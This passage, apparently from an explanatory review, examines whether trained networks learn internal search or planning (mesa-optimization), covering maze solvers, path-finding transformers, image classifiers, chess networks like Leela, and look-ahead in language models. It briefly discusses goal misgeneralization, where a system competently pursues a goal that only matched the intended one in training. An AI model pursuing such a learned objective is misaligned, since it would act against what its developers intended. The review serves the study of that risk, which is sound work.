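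A single attention layer doesn't fit the strict definition well. In the worked example, the loss is 10 at *w* = 0 and 2.5 at *w* = 1, but the attention sum calculates neither number. It computes a prediction directly from the examples, like the maze agent that subtracts its position from the exit's. The network doesn't compare two values of *w* or represent the loss separately, although an observer can describe its calculation as a step that reduces a loss. A deep network that makes a series of improved estimates fits the definition better, though the evidence that deep networks do exactly this is less direct.

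Safety researchers mainly worry about an objective that concerns outcomes in the world and leads a system to choose actions its developers do not want. The regression loss only ranks ways of fitting the current sequence and does not depend on which sequence comes next. Lowering it usually improves predictions, which the base objective also rewards.

Even so, an internal objective that suits the training sequences can be wrong for new ones. Von Oswald and colleagues gave their sequence predictors regression problems in the form *x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂, .... The predictors improved with more examples but did worse than they could have, because they had learned to treat every neighbouring pair as an example. In the sequence 1, 2, 2, 4, that adds the false pair (2, 2) to the real pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the best-fitting slope falls from 2 to about 1.56. This mismatch is much like "reach something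 red" in the maze with blue doors, except that it caused inaccurate predictions rather than skilful action towards the wrong goal.

The regression experiments weaken one theoretical objection to mesa-optimization, that a half-built optimizer might be useless and gradient descent therefore couldn't find the complete one. A single step from 0 to 3 already brings the prediction closer to 6, and each additional layer can improve on it, so training can build this optimizer gradually. Training may not be able to build a search over actions as gradually, because an agent also has to predict where each action leads.

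## Training experiments on path-finding

Finding a route is a good test of whether training can produce search over actions, because the right first move often depends on something several moves away. Researchers have trained small networks to find routes using labelled pictures, next-token prediction or rewards. Many of these networks do so reliably, but most of the procedures researchers have identified inside them do not compare routes.

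### From small mazes to large ones

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained convolutional networks on pictures of 50,000 mazes, each 9 by 9 squares including the walls. The networks had to mark every square on the shortest path from start to exit, and a maze counted as solved only if all the squares were right. Some networks were feed-forward, with separate weights for every layer. The others were recurrent in depth, meaning they ran one block of four layers several times with the same weights.

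Both the recurrent and the feed-forward networks solved more than 97 per cent of new mazes of the training size. On larger mazes of 13 by 13 squares, with 44 layers of computation, the recurrent networks solved 30 per cent and the feed-forward networks 23 per cent. Extra running time made a bigger difference, but only the recurrent networks could use it, because a feed-forward network has no block to repeat. Recurrent networks trained with 20 repetitions of the block solved about half of the larger mazes, and over 70 per cent when the researchers ran them for five more repetitions.

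Running these networks for much longer ruined their answers. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, fixed this with two changes. They fed the picture of the maze back into the network at every repetition, and they trained the network to improve half-finished solutions from random points in its own computation. Networks trained only on 9 by 9 mazes then solved 97 per cent of 59 by 59 mazes, compared with 83 per cent without the second change. The networks with both changes also solved 74 out of 100 mazes of 201 by 201, and 20 of the 26 failures had only one wrong pixel.

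The learned procedure could recover from interference. When the researchers moved the exit two steps closer to the start partway through the computation, the network corrected its path within a few repetitions. When they replaced its activations with those from a different maze, it still solved the maze in its input.

In a preliminary experiment, Bansal and colleagues also penalized networks for using many repetitions. These networks solved 93.8 per cent of 33 by 33 mazes but none of the 59 by 59 mazes. Despite this speed bias, they learned a procedure that worked on mazes larger than those in training, though it did not extend as far as it did without the penalty.

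All these networks did much better than the percolation network that classified grids by their density. The training signal may be part of the reason. The percolation network received one label for each grid, whereas the maze networks received a label for every square, and a maze's density gives no information about which squares are on the path.

### Dead-end filling

Any maze without loops can be solved by filling in dead ends until none are left. A dead end is an open square, other than the start or exit, that has only one open neighbour. Suppose the route runs from the start through A and B to the exit, and a side passage leads from B through X to Y, where it stops. The first round fills Y, which makes X a dead end, and the second round fills X, leaving only the route.

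This rule suits a recurrent convolutional network. Each round depends only on a square's immediate neighbours, which a small filter covers, and larger mazes only need more rounds. But the rule fails on mazes with loops, because every square in a loop has at least two open neighbours and so never gets filled in.

In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024), Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues used this weakness to identify what Bansal and colleagues' best network had learned. They ran both the network and dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of various sizes and numbers of loops. The outputs were the same for 98.8 per cent of the mazes, including many where both wrongly left a loop in the answer. These shared mistakes are better evidence that the network had learned dead-end filling than shared correct answers are, because all correct methods give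 the same answer to a maze with only one solution.

The network seems to have learned only an approximation of dead-end filling, which partly depends on the start being at a dead end, as it was in every training maze. Dead-end filling also works when the start has several open neighbours, but on such mazes the network's accuracy fell from 100 to 72 per cent, even when they were the same size as the training mazes.

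Dead-end filling is not search by the strict definition, because it doesn't propose or score routes. It removes a square because of the square's neighbours, not because there is a better way to the exit. If a loop offers a short way and a long way round, dead-end filling keeps both, whereas a procedure that compared routes by length would drop the longer one. So it doesn't compare routes, even though it could be described as eliminating wrong ones. The network's errors on looped mazes are therefore evidence that it does not search.

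Knutson and colleagues suggest that these errors may be goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. In the training mazes, the shortest path was always the same as the squares left after filling dead ends. But if the network only applies a filling rule, the rule generalizes wrongly and no mesa-objective is involved.

They also trained new networks on mazes that included loops. Even a small share of loops greatly improved overall accuracy, but these networks did worse on larger mazes, and the researchers could not match their behaviour to any known algorithm. This fits poorly with the argument that varied tasks favour general procedures, because the networks trained without loops had learned a rule that worked on mazes of any size.

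### The star graph

A text predictor has to produce a route one step at a time. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a simple route-finding task that networks fail to learn under teacher forcing, where they see the true earlier tokens. In a star graph, several arms lead away from a central starting node, and the goal is at the end of one of them. For example, a graph with two arms might be:

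- 5 → 8 → 3 → 2
- 5 → 1 → 6 → 4

The network reads the links in random order, followed by the start (5) and the goal (2). It then has to produce the path 5, 8, 3, 2.

After the 5, the model must choose between 8 and 1, so it has to find out which arm ends at 2. It could follow both arms outwards and compare where they end. It could also work back from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 8, which involves no choices because only one link leads into each node.

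The remaining nodes are easy to predict. Once the true token 8 is in the input, the network only has to find the link that starts with 8 to predict 3, and then the link that starts with 3 to predict 2. As in the example of the two corridors that don't branch, a network that guesses the first node and looks up the rest has a loss of only one bit per graph. With ten arms, the loss is 3.3 bits.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained networks on 200,000 graphs of one shape and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The networks were a small transformer, the pretrained language model GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which carries information along the text in a recurrent state. With two arms and five nodes per path, all three found the right path 48 to 50 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. With five arms, they found it about 20 per cent of the time, which is also no better than guessing.

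The networks had learned to look up each next node but not how to choose the first one. When the researchers put a randomly chosen first node into the input, the networks followed that arm to its end at least 95.9 per cent of the time on graphs with up to ten arms, whether or not it led to the goal.

Changing the training target had large effects on GPT-2 Large, as these accuracies (in per cent) show:

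| Arms | Nodes per path | Standard training | First node only | Whole path at once | Reversed path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 0 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 99.9 |

When the network had to write the path in reverse, starting from the goal, it could find each node with a single lookup. Its success shows that it can learn lookups, which don't require planning.

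Predicting the whole path at once is a harder test. The researchers replaced the true earlier tokens in the input with a meaningless token, so the network had to work out the route internally. GPT-2 Large learned to do this on several graphs, and it became accurate on the later nodes first, as one would expect if it worked back from the goal. The other two networks failed on every graph, except that the small transformer solved the simplest one. In most of the failures, the network could not fit its training data.

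The results for the first node alone show that this choice is hard to learn even without the shortcut, so the shortcut doesn't merely distract the network from an easy choice. Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute the difficulty to the loss, which improves only if several operations in a row are all correct. With ten candidate operations for each of four steps, for example, only one of 10,000 combinations works. The later nodes on the path could have provided feedback on the individual steps, but they no longer do once the network can predict them using the shortcut.

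This is a small-scale version of the 2019 paper's worry that parts of an optimization algorithm may be useless on their own. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that the problem becomes much easier if a network tends to use the same operation at every step, since it then has only ten possibilities to try. The recurrent maze networks have this tendency built in, but Mamba does not, because its recurrence runs along the text instead of through its layers.

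*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) describes the path-star task as a proposed counterexample to the idea that next-token prediction is enough to learn any task. But results on other graphs suggest that the failure to learn it depends heavily on the shape of the star.

### Working back through trees

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, also used standard next-token prediction, and their network learned to look ahead. They trained a six-layer transformer on 150,000 random trees with 16 nodes and at most two children per node. The network read a tree's links in shuffled order, along with the goal and the root, and had to write the path from the root to the goal. It wrote the complete path correctly for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees.

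The difference probably arises because a tree can branch at many points along the route. At the last branch before the goal, one lookup may be enough to pick the right child. One level higher it takes two, and so on, so the training data contains problems that range from easy to hard. In a star graph, only the first choice is difficult, and it requires all the steps at once.

Brinkmann and colleagues traced how the network chooses each node and found that it works backward from the goal, which they call backward chaining. The first layer combines the two ends of each link at one position in the text and copies the goal to the position where the network makes its prediction. Starting from the goal, each later layer can find the link that leads into the current node and copy the node at the other end. If the goal is 6 and the links are 1 → 2, 2 → 4 and 4 → 6, successive layers retrieve 4 and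 then 2, so the next step from 1 is 2.

To test this explanation, they replaced an attention head's output on one tree with its output on another tree that had the same node at the relevant distance above the goal. If the head only retrieves that node, the swap should not reduce performance. The network kept nearly all of its performance for goals up to five steps away.

Five layers of chaining can climb only five links. For more distant goals, the network also works back from other nodes, stores these pieces of path at positions in the text that it doesn't otherwise need, and joins them. Disrupting the stored pieces had no effect when the goal was up to four steps away and a substantial effect when it was more than five steps away. As a heuristic for distant goals, the network also favours children that have children of their own.

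Backward chaining uses a represented goal, and the resulting path depends on that goal. But each node in a tree has only one parent, so there are no alternatives to choose between on the way back. The network therefore represents a goal without searching in the strict sense, like the maze agent that subtracts its position from the exit's.

The detailed analysis covers only inputs that list the links from the leaves up to the root. The input format also gave each node one token for the start of a link and another for the end, which may have made the lookups easier to learn. Writing out the steps reduces the number of layers needed. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) gives a construction in which a single layer finds the path from goal to root, one node at a time.

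### Graphs with several ways back

Working backwards is harder when several links can lead into the same node. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Kim and He (2024) trained six-layer transformers on such graphs, whose links never form a loop. The networks had to predict only the next node on a path to the goal. This is like the hard first choice in the star-graph task, without the easy tokens that follow it.

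The networks' success depended on the graphs they were trained on. In ordinary random graphs, one or two steps of lookahead are usually enough to identify the right node, and a network trained on them often failed on problems that needed five. The researchers then built a balanced collection, with equal numbers of problems for each amount of lookahead up to 20 steps and no useful shortcuts. A network trained on it was almost perfect on all the types of graph they tested. When they limited the lookahead in training to 12 steps, the network could solve problems that needed 13 or 14 steps but no more.

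GPT-2 Large had failed to learn the first node of a star graph in isolation, but Saparov and colleagues trained on 883 million examples, over 4,000 times as many as Bachmann and Nagarajan used. They also mixed easy and hard problems, which may have let the network learn one step before it had to combine several. Even their network trained only on star graphs, with varying numbers and lengths of arms, did reasonably well on the balanced problems.

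The researchers found a procedure that merges paths inside the successful networks. At each node's position, the network stores a set of nodes reachable from that node, and each layer extends these sets by combining them. If node 3 is reachable from node 1, and node 5 from node 3, the network records that node 5 is reachable from node 1. The distance covered can double with every layer, so five layers are enough for 20 steps. The researchers identified the procedure in almost all the examples they examined, but did not find it in an untrained network.

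This method is closer to search than backward chaining is. If the network ends by checking which possible next node has the goal in its set of reachable nodes, it is comparing alternatives by a yes-or-no score. But the analysis only shows how the network assembles the correct path, so we don't know whether it also evaluates wrong ones. The network may also store the nodes from which each node can be reached, and work from the goal back to the start.

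Graphs that are too hard for a network can lead it to learn a heuristic. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied the simpler task of deciding which nodes are connected. They prove that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can do this when the graph's diameter, the number of steps between its two farthest-apart nodes, is at most 3 to the power of *L*. That is 9 steps for two layers and 27 for three.

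According to their analysis, the network learns the general algorithm from training graphs within this limit, and a rule based on how many links each node has from graphs beyond it. When they removed the graphs beyond the limit from the training data, both the simplified and standard transformers learned the exact algorithm. The percolation result fits this pattern, since a path across one of those grids takes at least 99 steps, although that network had a different design.

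### Prediction and reward on the same graph

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, trained a one-layer transformer first by prediction and then with rewards. All the routes ran through a single 100-node graph. The graph was not part of the input, so the network had to store the graph's links in its weights. Each training text contained a start, a goal and a path produced by a random walk. The texts covered about a fifth of the node pairs connected by a path.

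The analysis assumes that the network's prediction depends only on the current node and the goal, and the attention patterns of the trained networks support this. Under this assumption, the best predictor reproduces the frequencies in the training paths, as it did at the junction. If no training path heading for node 9 passed through node 4, the predictor's output at node 4 for that goal can be anything, even if other paths contain the links from 4 to 7 and from 7 to 9.

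In the second stage, the network wrote its own paths between the training pairs and received a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues prove that the loss in policy gradient, the basic version of this method, equals the prediction loss on the valid paths the network has just written. They attribute the method's better performance to exploration. By trying new paths to a given goal, the network visits nodes that the original texts did not cover for that goal, and learns what to do there.

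The reward therefore improved the network's data without requiring it to search. After either kind of training, a table of probabilities for each combination of node and goal would reproduce its behaviour. Wang and colleagues also tried Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate the value of each move. Such a network scores alternative moves, but here it could retrieve the scores from its weights without working out where the moves lead. The setup was unfavourable to search because a single layer has little capacity for it and the graph never changed.

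Reward training with policy gradient kept reducing the variety of the network's paths, even after the network had solved every training problem. Q-learning preserved variety, but its value estimates were biased unless training also included feedback on individual steps.

### Larger graphs and larger networks

These experiments can establish causes because researchers choose the training data and can change one thing at a time. For example, reversing the path in the star-graph task changes only the order of the target tokens. Comparisons between experiments are less reliable. The star-graph and tree experiments differ in how the graphs branch, but also in the number of node labels and the notation for links, so my explanation based on branching would need its own test.

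It is also unclear how far the results carry over to larger networks. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on graphs of increasing size, with 14 random starts for each size. As the graphs grew, the share of networks that learned the task fell almost to zero. On graphs with up to 31 nodes, larger networks did not reliably need less training than smaller ones. Networks that wrote out their search step by step needed only three or four layers, but they still had trouble with larger graphs.

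They conclude that future transformers will not solve the task with standard training, though they acknowledge that much larger models might. All their networks were small and were trained only on graph problems, whereas a pretrained language model may already have learned useful operations from other text. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that a model that has seen step-by-step path-finding could learn the star graph much more easily.

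They suspect that teacher forcing causes similar failures in story-writing, where an author has to plan a twist before writing the scenes that prepare for it. A network could learn to explain the twist from the earlier scenes without learning to plan those scenes. They have not tested this and say it is unclear whether the failure affects ordinary text.

Most of these networks also received a complete map. An agent that learns from reward, such as the Sokoban agent, has to learn both what its moves do and which ones to choose.

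## Inside image classifiers and chess networks

Researchers designed the path-finding tasks so that they could analyse the results. Image classifiers and chess networks are usually larger, and people build them to classify pictures or play well. Both can learn by matching supplied targets. For an image classifier the target is the name of an object, and for a chess network it may be the results of a search program.

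### A classifier small enough to read

A linear classifier multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each class. Suppose one tells cats from dogs by two numbers between 0 and 1, for how pointed the ears are and how long the snout is. Training has produced these formulas:

- cat score = 3 × ears − 2 × snout
- dog score = −1 × ears + 2 × snout

An animal with 0.9 for ears and 0.3 for snout gets a cat score of 2.1 and a dog score of −0.3. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.92 and 0.08, so the answer is "cat".

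The classifier computes two scores and takes the larger, but this is not a search, because it never tries out an answer to see what would follow from it. Subtracting one formula from the other shows that the classifier answers "cat" whenever 4 × ears − 4 × snout is above zero, that is, whenever the ears number is larger than the snout number. This single threshold could replace the comparison of two scores and give the same answers. Since these four weights are the whole classifier, we can be sure that it contains no hidden search.

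### From edges to curves to objects

Convolutional networks usually end in a linear classifier too, but its inputs are features computed by the earlier layers. The best-studied example is InceptionV1, a Google network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI examined its first five layers. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, they found that these layers progress from raw pixels to boundaries and simple shapes such as curves and circles, and then to eyes and very small heads. Researchers have also described circuits for whole objects in the late layers, according to *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022). A circuit is a group of connected units that compute a feature together.

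*Curve Detectors* explains that curves were a convenient place to start because they are only a modest step beyond edges, which researchers already agreed that first layers often detect, and because artificial curves are easy to generate for tests. A curve detector adds signals from units that respond to edges along an arc and subtracts signals from units that respond to edges in conflicting directions.

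Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, worked out this algorithm from the weights. To check their understanding, they wrote the weights of an artificial version by hand, without copying the originals. Across a range of sizes and orientations, the hand-made units responded to artificial curves much as the natural ones did, though they handled colours and textures less well. This shows that the algorithm is enough to detect curves. When the OpenAI team removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, InceptionV1 misclassified animals facing right, so the network relies on that detector.

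These circuits build complicated features from weighted sums of simple ones, much as the network computes the cat and dog scores. They do not propose several answers and test them.

### Shortcuts and texture

A classifier may not use the features that people would use. The percolation network relied on density, and the networks trained on digits above vehicles ignored the vehicles. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and colleagues, 2018) found a similar shortcut in ordinary image classifiers, using pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 96 per cent of people's answers matched the shape, compared with about 22 per cent for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network.

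They then trained the same design on photographs repainted in the styles of many paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. The retrained network went by shape 81 per cent of the time. The design could therefore learn to rely on shape, and the first network had preferred texture because texture was good enough for the original photographs.

Vision transformers cut a picture into patches and treat each patch as a token, so a single attention layer can relate distant parts of the picture. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani et al., 2023) reported that its largest model relied on shape 87 per cent of the time. This is much closer to human behaviour, but it is not a sign of search, because a rule based on shape is as much a heuristic as a rule based on texture.

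### Why choosing the top class is not search

InceptionV1 scores 1,000 categories and outputs the one with the highest score. Hubinger and colleagues clearly meant something narrower by "search" than choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates, since they generally exclude image classifiers. If that choice counted as search, the classifier with four weights would also be searching, as would nearly every network with more than one possible output.

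The maze agent scores neighbouring squares by their distance to a stored exit, and one could change that exit while leaving the rest of the agent alone. The cat and dog classifier also scores its two labels, but it has no stored goal, such as "be accurate", to score them against. Gradient descent applied the standard of accuracy during training, and the finished classifier just computes the resulting formulas.

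A large classifier could still search before it produces its scores, for example by comparing several interpretations of a blurred shape and keeping the one that best fits the rest of the picture. The published circuits contain nothing like this, but that is only weak evidence that InceptionV1 doesn't do it, because researchers best understand the early layers, where each unit covers a small patch of the picture. A comparison between whole objects would have to happen in later layers.

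Even the early layers are not fully understood. *Curve Detectors* acknowledges that not every neuron is meaningful, and when researchers later split the activity of these layers into finer features, they found curve detectors that earlier work on single neurons had missed. The circuit researchers were also looking for visual features, so they might not have recognised a search. Theoretical arguments, such as the fixed number of layers and the success of shortcuts, are better reasons than the circuit research to doubt that image classifiers search.

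### Chess without a search program

In chess, whether a move is good often depends on the opponent's reply and what comes after it. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that a plain network would need something like tree search to play well. Their conjecture was about agents that learn from reward, and it assumed "reasonable computational constraints", since with unlimited memory a network could store every answer.

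In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used labels instead of rewards. They took 10 million games from the chess site Lichess and had the chess program Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. Stockfish searches through possible continuations, and producing all 15.3 billion estimates took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor. They divided the chances of winning into 128 bands and trained transformers to predict the right band for a position and a move, which is a classification task, like naming the object in a picture.

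Ordinary code runs the network once for every legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate. The complete system therefore compares alternatives by a score, looking one move ahead, but programmers wrote that comparison. The network has to produce each estimate in a single pass.

The researchers had several systems play each other and solve 10,000 puzzles. In the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points higher than their opponent can expect to score about 91 per cent of the available points.

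| System | Tree search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest transformer (270 million weights) | No | 2299 | 95.4 |
| AlphaZero's move-choosing network alone | No | 1777 | 56.1 |
| AlphaZero with search | Yes | 2470 | 95.6 |
| Leela's move-choosing network alone | No | 2292 | 88.6 |
| Leela with search | Yes | 2858 | 99.6 |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8 |

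On Lichess, the largest transformer reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. The two groups of opponents have separate ratings, which may explain part of the gap. Tactical mistakes may explain more of it, since strong players who examined the games found that most losses to programs resulted from a single tactical blunder. In one game, the transformer took a pawn with its bishop and lost a piece to the pawn move that followed.

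It also had trouble finishing games. Every forced win Stockfish found counted as a 100 per cent chance of winning, so training didn't favour a checkmate in three moves over one in five, and the network sometimes switched between winning plans. To fix this, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the top moves when all of them looked completely winning. The network therefore earned its ratings with a little help from a search program.

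A smaller version of the network, rated 2054 against programs, dropped to 1539 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares. A general search procedure would still work from an unusual starting position, although it might evaluate positions less accurately. The drop suggests that the network relied heavily on patterns from ordinary games.

Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of weights the same, because a network might carry out successive steps of a search in successive layers. Networks with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 79.5, 81.3 and 79.5 per cent of puzzles, compared with 54.7 per cent for two layers. Adding layers helps, but only up to around 16. This pattern would fit a short search, but many kinds of pattern recognition also need several layers.

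Most positions in a new game never appeared in training, which rules out simple memorization. The researchers therefore conclude that the transformer learned an approximation of Stockfish's search-based evaluation. The network could still be using a large collection of heuristics that work in new positions, and its playing strength doesn't show whether it does this or searches internally. The 2019 conjecture may be right if the network searches, but is wrong at this level of play if it uses only heuristics.

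### Look-ahead in Leela's network

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program that combines a network with tree search. The network learns from labels, although its training games come from self-play and Ruoss and colleagues list the program under reinforcement learning. For each position, the network learns to predict each move's share of the search visits. If the search visits three moves 800, 150 and 50 times, the targets are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. Training uses the same log loss as for an image classifier. A second output learns to predict the result of the game.

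*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied a Leela network that had learned from the searches of an earlier version. The researchers switched off the search program and looked only at the move the network chose in one pass through its 15 layers. The network is a transformer with 109 million weights that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so they could examine what it stores about each square.

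The study used about 22,500 puzzles, chosen from 900,000 because the chess network solved them and a weaker one did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook gives checkmate on h4, the third move counting both sides. If the network looks ahead, the rook move to h4 should affect its choice of the knight move to g6.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position that mattered a lot to Leela but little to the weaker network. They then copied the activations for one square from Leela's run on the altered position into its run on the original. Doing this at the third move's target square in one of the later layers reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a drop in probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Excluding the first move's target and the altered square, even the most influential of the other squares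 reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

They also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's target square back to the first's. Setting this connection, one of about 1.5 million attention values, to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the legal moves of a particular piece. When the researchers stopped these heads from passing on the consequences of the third move, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles in that test.

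A probe identified the third move's target square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent on an untrained copy of the network. Together with the interventions, this is good evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them. But look-ahead was especially likely in these puzzles, many of which involved sacrifices, so the results do not show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games. The researchers also followed only one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several lines, a process they say might be called search.

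### Does the network compare lines of play?

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found similar effects for the fifth move and weaker ones for the seventh. He also studied 609 puzzles in which the network was about evenly divided between two good first moves, each starting a different line of play. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line.

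This is the best evidence so far that Leela's network compares alternatives, because information about where one line leads affects the choice between the two. But other results fit less well with a tree search, which has to work out the opponent's replies. When a reply landed on a different square from the other moves in the line, disrupting that square had no significant direct effect, although probes suggested that the network had information about the reply.

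The network may instead have learned patterns that span several moves, such as "sacrifice the knight on g6 if a rook can reach h4 and the king cannot escape". With this pattern, h4 would affect the choice of g6, a connection might link the two squares, and a probe could identify h4, all without the network simulating any moves. Cruz found that the same head responds to similar arrangements of squares whether they involve early or later moves, which suggests a reusable mechanism. But the network handles positions that lead to checkmate differently from others, as one would expect if it had learned specialised patterns. Cruz acknowledges that he cannot tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

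The network can also look ahead successfully and still choose another move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, a middle or late layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. When they repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on 8,648 of these puzzles, look-ahead appeared to work normally. The correct move was usually a forcing one, such as a check or capture, and in most cases the last layers had replaced it with a quieter move.

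To test whether a preference for cautious play was responsible, the researchers changed the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6 to about 92.4 per cent, although the network failed some puzzles it had solved before.

The network was not following its training target in these failures. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in training on the same puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1 per cent of its visits on average. The network's own estimates of who would win also favoured the position after the correct move over the one after its chosen move in 97 per cent of cases, so a program that compared the two positions by these estimates would usually have chosen correctly. Learned habits can therefore override what the network's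 look-ahead finds, which counts against calling it a mesa-optimizer in the strict sense.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, replaced parts of the network with simpler, more interpretable components and found that the network reasons about moves in parallel. They link this to its output design, which computes a score for every move at once. Considering moves in parallel could be part of a search, but an image classifier also computes all its class scores at once. Whether the chess network is searching depends on whether it works out where each move leads before scoring it.

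### The task or the loss?

InceptionV1 and Leela's network both learned to match fixed targets, and neither received rewards for the consequences of its answers. Yet Leela's network represents future moves that affect its output, while the known circuits of InceptionV1 only build up visual features. The task can explain this difference, but the type of loss cannot. Information about what happens several moves later helps predict how a search program will divide its visits, whereas naming an animal requires only information about what the picture shows. Rewarding an image classifier for each correct label, instead of using log loss, would not make looking ahead any more useful.

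The small-scale experiments of Ruoss and colleagues also suggest that what the network is trained to predict affects playing strength more than the choice of loss function does. Three loss functions gave puzzle scores between 80.6 and 82 per cent. Training the network to predict Stockfish's best move instead of the value of each move lowered the score from 83.3 to 65.7 per cent. Part of this drop came from having fewer training examples, but with equal numbers of examples, the network trained on best moves was still about 250 rating points weaker.

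The comparison between InceptionV1 and Leela is not a controlled experiment, because the two networks have different designs and researchers looked for look-ahead only in Leela. Rewards may also matter indirectly, because Leela's targets come from games in which the program tries to win. A more informative test would keep the game and the network the same and change only the objective. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) does this by taking a newer Leela network, which also learned by imitating search results, and training it further with reinforcement learning. The evidence of look-ahead cited in the paper comes from a different, smaller network, so researchers would first have to check whether the newer network looks ahead and then whether the rewards strengthen that look-ahead.

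## Inside pretrained language models

Looking ahead can help a language model predict ordinary pretraining text, even though nobody designed that text to reward it. The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word, and a poet often chooses the words in the middle of a line to lead up to the rhyme at its end. Researchers have therefore looked inside language models for representations of later words that form early and influence the words leading up to them.

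### Reading a future word is not enough

A probe can sometimes predict a future word from a model's activations. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes on models from three families. On ordinary text, the probes were less accurate for tokens further ahead, and at eight tokens they did no better than a guess based on word frequencies. On rhyming couplets, probes at the line break after the first line predicted the word that would end the second line, about eight tokens later. They were far more accurate than probes on ordinary text at that distance.

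This doesn't establish that the models were planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of the model's future tokens, but counting in twos requires no plan. A probe may also pick up information that the model never uses.

Hanna and Ameisen demonstrated the second problem with short stories. Each model had to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal, and they used a probe on the last token of the prompt to predict which of four animals it would be. For Llama-3 8B, the probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 out of 1 in nearly every layer. They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the story switched to the other animal less than 10 per cent of the time,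 and usually the animal stayed the same. The sentences also did little to prepare for a particular animal, as in "a small, curious fox", where "cat" would have fitted just as well.

They therefore require a representation of a later word to pass two causal tests before they call it planning:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word later.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that lead up to it.

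A model completing "The capital of Texas" may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". That would be forward planning. It would be backward planning only if the representation also caused the model to write "is", which is unlikely because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called.

### Preparing for later tokens

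*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two ways a model's work at one position could help it predict later tokens. In what the paper calls pre-caching, the model does work that is useless at the current position and only helps later. In what it calls "breadcrumbs", the work that best predicts the next token also happens to help with later ones.

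Wu and colleagues changed training so that it adjusted the computation at each position only to improve that position's own prediction, though later positions could still read the results. If a network trained this way predicts as well as one trained normally, it doesn't need pre-caching.

They first built an artificial task that does need computation in advance. At each position, a two-layer transformer received a random number *x* and usually had to repeat it. Occasionally it had to output the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers, which is much easier if it has already computed each sine. In the hardest version, any given sine had less than a one in ten chance of being needed. The normally trained network still learned to compute the sines in advance, and its scaled loss was 0.096. The short-sighted network's loss was 1.10, barely better than the 1.26 for always answering zero.

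The difference was much smaller on real text. A network with the smallest GPT-2's design had a loss of 3.28 after normal training and 3.40 after short-sighted training, compared with 5.33 for a network that could not use earlier positions. So breadcrumbs accounted for most of the benefit of earlier text. The training passages were only 64 tokens long, which left little room for pre-caching to help later predictions. Pre-caching became more important with size in a family of models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights.

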